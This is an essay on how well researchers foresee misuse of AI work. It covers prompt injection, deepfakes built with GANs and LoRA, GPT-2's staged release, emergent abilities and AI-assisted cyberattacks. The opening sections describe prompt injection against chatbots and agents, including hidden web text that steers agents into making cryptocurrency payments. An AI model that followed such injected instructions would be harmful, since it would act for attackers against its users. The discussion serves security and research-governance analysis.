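Prompt injection also seemed like an amusing flaw at first, but it became a practical problem much sooner. A language model receives its developer's instructions and any outside text as a single sequence of words, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Someone who controls the outside text can therefore insert instructions of their own.

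In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who wrote prompts for GPT-3, posted examples in which the model was supposed to translate a sentence but followed instructions in the sentence instead. The next day the programmer Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Within the week, people were using it to make a company's Twitter bot say silly things (Willison, 2022, *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack*). In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern", because he knew how to stop the older attacks that slip commands into websites and databases, but not this one.

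A reviewer that week could reasonably have called the attack a prank, because the bot could only write posts and the worst an attacker could do was embarrass its owner. Serious misuse required a model that could read web pages and email and then act on them, and one arrived within months. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and argued that once models read outside content and call other software, attackers can reach users remotely without talking to the model.

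Companies later gave models far more power. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can act for the user. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch had said little about how the company would deal with prompt injection. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, then publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that a researcher at OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, still called it unresolved in June 2026.

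That summer the attacks moved beyond demonstrations. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The same month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports show that criminals are attempting these attacks, but not how much they have stolen. Zscaler also sells protection against such threats.

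Criminals had prompt injection tools less than four years after the Twitter prank. Research on adversarial examples began nearly a decade earlier and produced thousands of papers, yet far fewer criminals used them. The most likely reason is that phishers had easier ways to get past a classifier than adversarial examples, whereas prompt injection is already easy because it requires only writing. A reviewer in 2022 who asked what attackers would do without each technique might have foreseen this difference, but would still have had to guess that people would soon let language models spend their money.

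### Does publishing an attack help defenders?

Willison wrote publicly about prompt injection the day after Goodside's examples appeared, whereas researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually warn its vendor before publishing. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on the number of attackers in the "Goldilocks zone" and on how much defenders gain. Defenders gain a good deal if they did not know about the problem, if more people start looking for a solution, and if a solution exists that they can distribute easily.

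Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI meets them less often, because it tends to exploit social habits instead of code. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software might detect such fakes, but a company using it would have to monitor its staff's calls and would sometimes flag real callers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion doesn't account for the other benefits of open science.

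Their framework helps identify the questions on which a decision depends, but answering several of them also requires forecasting. One is whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or a superficial change would remove it. Nobody could answer that for adversarial examples in 2013 or for prompt injection in 2022. Both weaknesses have turned out to be fundamental, so publication warned defenders without giving them a fix. The warning was still useful because developers can limit what an agent may do, or make it ask before it pays for something. How much the warning helped depended on whether companies would hold their products back, a business decision that reviewers of AI research are badly placed to predict.

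Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can use a published detector to learn how to avoid it. The reverse has happened with adversarial examples, an attack technique that is now also used for defence. Since 2023 artists have used Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, to add small adversarial changes to their pictures so that image generators can't easily learn to copy their style. In 2013 it would have been very hard to predict that illustrators would be among the main users of adversarial examples outside research.

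### From blurry faces to deepfakes

The image generators that Glaze is meant to frustrate have a much worse record of misuse than adversarial examples. In 2014 Goodfellow and others at the University of Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator, *G*, turns random numbers *z* into a picture. A discriminator, *D*, looks at a picture and estimates the probability that it is real. The discriminator adjusts itself to raise the following quantity, and the generator adjusts itself to lower it:

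*E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]*

Here *x* is a real picture and *E* is an average. If the generator is perfect, the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every picture, and the quantity equals −log 4.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, but it did not discuss real forgery. That concern would have seemed far-fetched at the time, because the generated faces were tiny, grey and blurred. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods.

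Four years later, misuse was much easier to foresee. Brundage and colleagues printed a row of generated faces from 2014 to 2017, which progress from blurry to nearly photographic. They expected convincing fake footage of politicians, and expected guilty people to dismiss real footage as fake. While they were writing, Reddit users began swapping women's faces into pornographic videos, which they called deepfakes. Brundage and colleagues added a paragraph about this, treating it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video as evidence. They also thought that a crackdown by websites had probably slowed the spread of the face-swapping tool.

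The forecasters' definition of malicious use covered harm to individuals, so they could have treated pornographic deepfakes as the main harm. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Fake political footage did appear later, but pornography, which the forecasters could already see in 2017, was the most common misuse.

GANs are less responsible for realistic fakes than their reputation suggests. The first popular deepfake software used a different kind of network, an autoencoder, and since 2022 most of the popular image generators have been diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. GANs did convince people that networks could produce realistic faces, and some diffusion models still include GAN-style training. Withholding the 2014 paper might have delayed realistic fakes, but there were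 other ways to make them.

### A cheaper way to adapt a model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) had even less to do with faces. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2021 as a way to save money when fine-tuning a large language model, which means training it further for a particular task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's numbers. LoRA leaves them alone and learns a small correction. If part of the model is a square table *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the corrected table is

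*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. In GPT-3, *d* is 12,288, so a full table holds about 151 million numbers. With *r* set to 4, *B* and *A* together hold about 98,000, some 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of GPT-3's tables, so the total saving was greater still: about 10,000 times fewer numbers to train, and a file of 35 megabytes for each new task instead of 350 gigabytes.

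The tests were all on language models. A reviewer in 2021 would have seen that some kind of training now took less computing power, much as in a paper on faster gradient descent.

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify. Within a few months hobbyists had applied LoRA to it. People could then create a small file that enabled the generator to depict a particular person, and share it online.

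In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding almost 35,000 image-generator variants made to depict identifiable people on two popular model-sharing websites. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants. The targets ranged from world-famous people to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The makers often used LoRA, which needed only a small set of photographs and a good home computer.

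These figures count tools. The number of abusive images could be far higher or lower, because one download can produce thousands of images or none. Not every variant was made for sexual images, though many of the descriptions suggested that purpose. The study also covers only publicly shared variants. Civitai, the website that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025.

By then users needed LoRA less. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women in ordinary photographs just by asking. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's pictures that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a broad definition of "sexualised", but even a small fraction of that total would be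 serious.

LoRA is a clearer failure of foresight than anything in the record of scaling laws or chain-of-thought prompting, because it led directly to widespread abuse in only two or three steps. But it is hard to fault a reviewer who cleared it. The paper was about language models, and the image generator needed for the abuse did not exist for another fourteen months. LoRA was also not indispensable, since in August 2022 a Google team introduced DreamBooth, a separate method for teaching an image generator a particular subject from a few photographs. Without LoRA, model variants for making deepfakes would have been larger and more expensive to produce, so there would probably have been fewer of them. But an enormous number of people use LoRA for harmless purposes, and withholding it would have left all of them worse off.

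### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

These papers on attacks and images came with no warning that anyone remembers. OpenAI gave a famous one in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. The company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. It published a small version and withheld the full model. Miles Brundage, the 2018 warning's lead author, had joined OpenAI and took part in the decision.

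OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 "an experiment" (quoted in Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written the next day) and did not claim to be sure it was right. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, reports that academics in the field mostly reacted badly. They said GPT-2 was nothing special because it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity.

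Howard thought this missed the point, since the public was reacting to what the model could do, not to how new its design was. But he doubted that secrecy would stop a foreign government planning to disrupt an election. He estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with mistakes. A government could easily afford that, but volunteers trying to build defences could not. Howard was sure people would use the model maliciously, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

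Other critics argued that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how these arguments were borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team released one later that year, he wrote that such models were dangerous and should be made public for that reason. It is hard to see what evidence would have led him to recommend withholding one.

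### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released larger versions over the rest of the year, in effect reviewing the same decision several times.

| 2019 | Largest version released by OpenAI | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| May | 355 million | The Grover team publishes its paper |
| August | 774 million | Two master's students at Brown University publish their own full-size copy |
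| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI reports on its monitoring and releases the full model |

The students wanted to show that partial release was pointless because the model was easy to copy. Copying it had taken six months, while Howard had guessed at least two. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how much staged release depended on other groups' cooperation. An undergraduate had also tried to reproduce the model. After talking to OpenAI and others, he chose not to publish his full-size version, which performed poorly anyway.

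During these months OpenAI watched for misuse and shared GPT-2 with outside researchers. In November it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had built anything. It acknowledged that it could not see everything.

Tests by OpenAI's partners were less reassuring. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of news stories generated by the full model at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already released. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies. And in October Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a version of GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments for a public consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments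 the government website received, and people whom Weiss tested could not tell them from real ones. He then told the agency and withdrew them. So GPT-2 could already do some of what OpenAI had feared, but hardly anyone seems to have used it maliciously.

### Was the warning false, early or aimed at the wrong harm?

The warning about GPT-2 itself was almost certainly a false alarm. Usually nobody can check whether withholding a model was necessary, but the full GPT-2 has been public since November 2019, and no serious misuse of it is known. The fairest objection is that GPT-2 was dangerous only briefly, because criminals had no reason to use it once much better models arrived, but that doesn't justify the warning about GPT-2 itself.

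OpenAI's forecast about language models was early, and all of the misuses it listed have since happened. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators had used its models to write and translate comments and articles and to invent online personas. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. In a 2024 phishing experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked a link in personalised emails written by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts.

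The effects on public opinion look smaller than people feared in 2019. OpenAI rated the impact of the five operations on a scale from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2, the rating for operations that post in several places without reaching a real audience. Anthropic found that none of the content from the network it examined had gone viral. Language models make propaganda easier to write, but finding readers may always have been the harder part.

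However, *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) found something close to what OpenAI had predicted. After a Russian-linked news site began using GPT-3, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study shows that the propaganda became cheaper to produce, but it doesn't show that it changed any elections.

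Threat reports are also an incomplete record. A company can see only its own users, and it chooses which cases to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that such sources rarely establish whether AI caused a trend in cyberattacks or only coincided with it, and the same applies to propaganda. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. Operators who run models on their own computers may never appear in these reports.

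The warning named real misuses but gave most prominence to large volumes of false text. It did not mention hacking, which has probably become the more serious problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers increasingly report that attackers, some of them linked to governments, use their models in cyber operations. Omitting hacking was sensible in a review of GPT-2, which could barely write a working program, but it was a gap in a forecast about later models, and OpenAI had presented the decision partly as practice for those.

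## Why can a harmless result become hazardous later?

The best AI models of late 2026 can break into a simulated company network as well as write working programs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the network, called Zero Energy, to test whether AI could break into a well-defended target. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two later OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network had taken five months to prepare and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold out much longer.

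A published method of attacking such networks would have been little use to a beginner relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same beginner might have put it into practice with an unrestricted GPT-6 Astra. A paper can become more hazardous like this while its text stays the same. Models can become strong enough to use the method, later techniques can add to it, and using it can become cheap. Someone may also combine the paper with another one, or people may come to depend on whatever the method attacks.

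### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Chain-of-thought prompting helped much only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters, and no scaling law would have revealed that threshold. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that scaling laws predict a model's loss. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any particular ability affects only a tiny part of it. The paper compares abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

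Suppose a model learns to add, so that the probability it gives to the right answer to a sum rises from 10% to 90%, and that one token in 100,000 is such an answer. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. But the average loss over all tokens, which is about 2, falls by only 0.00002, too little for anyone to notice.

Ganguli and colleagues collected three cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

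| Test | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Some cases are more convincing than others. DeepMind trained no version of Gopher between about 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so its improvement between those sizes could have been gradual. The Google model's score is still low at the larger size, though it had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

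Developers may also not know what an existing model can do, because nobody has given it the right input. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. So a reviewer can misjudge a paper because current models already have an ability that nobody has discovered yet.

### Are sudden abilities real?

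*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* tokens of an answer right with probability *p^k*. If we treat each of GPT-3's answers to addition problems as four separate digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for the whole answer correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% for each digit, which is a much steadier climb.

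Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit and found that it improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

This is a good argument about measurement, but it should reassure a reviewer less than it seems to, because misuse often earns no partial credit either. A break-in that fails at the last step may gain the attacker nothing. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and every one must succeed:

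| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Attackers can often retry a failed step, so real success rates would be higher. But gradual improvement in each step can still turn an attack that almost always fails into one that regularly succeeds. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reasoning, someone may see this change coming by measuring the separate steps instead of counting only completed attacks, which won't reveal the change until it happens.

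The dispute is not quite settled. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Forecasters have had some success predicting particular abilities. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it also described a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance appear in smaller models. They could then sometimes predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much computation as those they had studied.

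All these methods require someone to choose an ability beforehand and write a test for it. A laboratory can do that for programming, but the reviewer of a basic paper usually doesn't know which ability would make the paper dangerous.

### Small improvements add up

Existing models would keep improving even if developers stopped training larger ones. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a finished model. These include giving it tools or better prompts, linking several copies of it into an agent, choosing the best of many answers, and training it a little further on better data.

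These techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. For a model trained with computation *C* and improved by a technique, they estimated the computation *C′* that an unimproved model would need to reach the same score, and calculated the gain as *C′ / C*.

The researchers used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for a small model that beat a larger one with the technique's help. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better on the GSM8K word problems with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times the computation to train. On these problems, chain-of-thought prompting therefore helped at least as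 much as a roughly ninefold increase in training computation.

| Technique | Gain on the tests where it helped most | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests, up to 67 on one | None | 10 times |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Using tools such as a calculator (Toolformer) | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
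| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that writes, tests and revises code (LATS) | More than 10 | None | 80 times |

Most of the techniques they reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. An improvement that cost 0.01% as much would cost $5,000, which someone could afford without being able to pay for training such a model.

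The individual figures are not very reliable. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and a large gain may only mean that extra training does little for that task. Google had also trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and colleagues found that this prompting produced much smaller gains in newer models. Their general conclusion has held up better, as developers have since built tool use, written reasoning and agents into their main products.

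One of their cases shows why a reviewer might miss the combined effect. DeepMind's AlphaCode team added six techniques, one at a time, to a billion-parameter model that wrote programs. The share of problems it solved started at 6.7%, then went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions appeared to lower the score slightly, but the six together nearly doubled it. A reviewer who assessed only the third technique, after which the score fell from 7.7% to 6.8%, would have seen no reason for concern.

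Davidson and colleagues suspected that when two techniques help with the same task, their combined gain is much lower than the product of their separate gains, which would be 234 for techniques with gains of 9 and 26. They had too little data to say how much lower. A reviewer has the same problem when estimating what a new technique will add to others, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

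### The same attack becomes cheap

Hazard can also grow even when attackers gain no new capabilities. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers. They searched exhaustively and learned from each failure immediately, so in minutes they could find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

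The attackers ran software that security testers had designed for checking defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A reviewer who had cleared that software because a skilled person could already do everything it did would have misjudged its effect, despite being right that it wasn't novel.

Cost matters because an attack is worth attempting when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a criminal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing $20,000 from a small company. The attempt is worth $20 on average, so it loses money if it takes $500 of a skilled person's time. If it costs only $5, it is profitable, and so are attempts on thousands of similar companies.

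Some difficult attacks are already cheap. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned those fixes into a working attack with about $1,000 of computation. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim just loaded a web page. Publishing fixes early was much safer when an expert needed longer to turn one into an attack than Mozilla needed to send out the update.

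Withholding details from a paper also becomes less useful when expertise is easy to obtain. A researcher who publishes a finding but withholds the code is relying on the work of rebuilding it to deter most attackers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a software flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. If that becomes common, a one-sentence description of some results may reveal nearly as much as the full paper.

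### Papers that do harm only together

LoRA and Stable Diffusion each had many harmless uses, but together they gave hobbyists a cheap way to make deepfakes of particular people. A reviewer who wanted to catch such combinations would have to check each paper against all the others. In a field with 10,000 other papers, a new paper belongs to 10,000 possible pairs and about 50 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, but nobody can check them all to find the exceptions.

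Useful combinations of findings can go unnoticed for years. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil thins the blood, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups, and no one had suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. Similar gaps may protect society from some harmful combinations, but language models can search for these much faster than Swanson could.

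There is some evidence that language models can help people find harmful uses for harmless research. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that three models could turn well-intentioned papers on language technology into plausible plans for harmful research. However, the researchers had chosen the 51 papers for their potential for misuse, no one carried out the plans, and the models gave the plans very different ratings. The experiment also tested only a simple form of recombination, in which the models started from one paper at a time and searched for datasets to go with it. Still, it suggests that an attacker no longer needs to spot such connections personally.

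### What people come to depend on

A harmless result can become hazardous, without any improvement in the attack, when people start using vulnerable systems for important things. In 1970, a fast way to find the prime factors of large numbers would have been a curiosity. By 2000, the same method could have exposed much of online banking, because banks had come to rely on RSA encryption, which fast factoring would break. Prompt injection became dangerous in a similar way, but within about three years, as companies gave language models access to email and payments.

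A result can become more or less hazardous as defences change. In early November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed the growing risk of cyberattacks on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Leaving a minor flaw unfixed had been an acceptable risk while few people were looking for it. AI also speeds up repairs. For example, the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. A paper describing one of those flaws becomes less dangerous as users install the fix. An NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders do for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

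When that warning came in early November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported an increase in attacks that had begun in September. Even specialists who watch for such a change may recognise it only weeks after it starts, so a month without a reported increase should not reassure a reviewer much.

### What could a reviewer have known?

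Some of what later made these papers hazardous already existed when they appeared, and some of it did not.

| Result | What a reviewer could have known | What depended on later work |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (2021) | OpenAI had announced an image generator, DALL-E, five months earlier, and LoRA's authors wrote that it should work on many kinds of network | A good image generator that anyone could modify |
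| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | It improved GPT-3, which was already on sale, so earlier safety tests might be out of date | Training models to reason at length |
| Prompt injection (2022) | OpenAI had taught GPT-3 to use a web browser nine months earlier | Agents that people trusted with email and money |

In each case, the reviewer could have identified the missing complement, or at least its general type, from work already published. Given WebGPT, the early view of prompt injection as a prank looks careless, because a model that reads web pages will read whatever an attacker puts there. But the reviewer could not have known when good versions of these complements would arrive, how much they would cost, or how far people would trust them.

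It can be easier to predict when a threshold will be crossed if it is close. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. If that lag holds, downloadable models, whose safeguards any user can remove, will be able to break into a network like Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. A reviewer of a paper on network attacks in December 2026 can therefore try the method with the strongest model available, and treat a success as a warning that most attackers will have a model capable of it in half a year.

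A forecast of misuse also depends on future discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods, because anyone who could say today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

Reviewers can still allow for later discoveries without naming them. Davidson and colleagues recommended treating the result of any test of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, and acting before that result reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a model as able to do a dangerous task if it succeeded one time in ten. A reviewer could leave a similar margin by asking whether a paper would still be safe if models improved as much as they would with ten times the training computation. This margin covers improvements in abilities that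 the reviewer has already thought of, so it would not have helped with LoRA, where the danger came from a different kind of model.

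## How well do researchers and experts foresee harm when tested?

To test foresight properly, researchers would ask reviewers to rate a large set of papers for hazard before publication, then compare the ratings several years later with the misuse that followed. No published study appears to have done this. Serious misuse is so rare that the test would need thousands of papers to include a few cases, and nobody seems to keep a register of which papers contributed to which attacks. Researchers have instead tested parts of the task, such as whether authors look for harm at all and whether two groups of reviewers worry about the same papers.

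### What authors write about harm

The largest set of dated predictions comes from the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 of them in *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words, and in about 10% of the papers the researchers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable".

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the consequences described in a random sample of 300 broader impact statements. About 24% of the statements discussed bias or fairness, 19% privacy, and 6% effects on the media, such as misinformation. These figures include benefits, such as protecting privacy, as well as harms. Only about 10% of the statements indicated when the consequences might arrive, and they were rarely more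 precise than "immediate" or "in the long run". Nobody can score a prediction that harm might happen some day, because no outcome could prove it wrong.

Some authors argued that their work would make little difference to misuse. One team wrote that its method improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one, and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. That may well be true of their paper, but LoRA also only reduced the computing needed for an existing capability, and it still helped hobbyists produce deepfakes.

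A few of the 2020 statements are now old enough to check. The GPT-3 paper has the longest, at 4,337 words. It named misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays as possible misuses, and people have since used language models for all of them. At the same conference, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel presented *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which helped make diffusion models the leading kind of image generator. They warned that such models could produce fake pictures of high-profile figures for political purposes. People have since made such pictures, but much of the abuse was sexual, as with the earlier deepfakes.

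Both teams foresaw harm fairly well, but after GPT-2 and the first deepfakes, the field already had a list of things people might do with generated text and images, which the teams could apply to a new model. The two papers are also a poor sample, since they stand out only because they later became important.

Even when a harmful use is the subject of a paper, researchers often don't mention that others could misuse their work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since revised) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced an AI agent for breaking into computer systems. Only 57% mentioned that someone could misuse the agent, and 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Counting general security advice as well, 31% offered defenders something. But 91% described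 precautions that kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, so the researchers had thought about harm to their own laboratories and test targets.

An audit of this kind measures what authors wrote, which may be less than they foresaw, because space is limited and authors have little reason to alarm the people deciding whether to accept their paper. Most of the papers also came out before the main security conferences tightened their ethics rules for 2026. But these reasons don't easily explain one of the audit's smaller findings. In nine of the 54 papers, authors noted that future models would change how well their agent worked. Most presented this as an improvement, and only two added that it would also make the agent more open to abuse. Yet moving such an agent to a stronger model may need little more than a change of settings.

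Interviews give a better idea of what researchers think about before they write. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities whose applied research had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already worked on something that turned out to have such consequences. One had released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it, and received more than a million hostile inputs. Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, but these boards protect study participants, and US rules bar them from considering wider effects on society.

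The interviews are better evidence of habits than of ability, since a person who never tries to anticipate harm might still be good at it. Many of the consequences were also mild, such as an app that showed some users unsuitable content. But 13 of the researchers described a bad surprise that changed a later decision, and three of them dropped a project or an idea. This partly supports Partnership on AI's view that anticipation improves with practice, at least when researchers learn of the consequences.

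### Do reviewers worry about the same papers?

If two groups of reviewers read the same paper and only one flags it, at least one group has made a mistake. So the more often groups disagree, the less accurate they can be on average, even when nobody knows the right answer.

In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured agreement between reviewers by secretly sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out. One committee flagged 23 of these papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

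The committees agreed on which papers raised ethical problems slightly more often than expected by chance. They disagreed on 39 papers, about a ninth fewer than the roughly 44 expected if they had flagged papers at random at the same rates. On whether to accept a paper, they disagreed 203 times, about a third fewer than the roughly 310 expected from random decisions.

Part of the reason may be that it is hard to pick a few unusual papers out of hundreds, whatever the criterion. The committees agreed no better on which papers were best. One selected 29 for special presentation and the other 25, and again they had three in common. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using reviews from ICLR, another large conference, and finds almost the same rate of disagreement over acceptance as the 2021 experiment, so the disagreement does not seem unique to NeurIPS.

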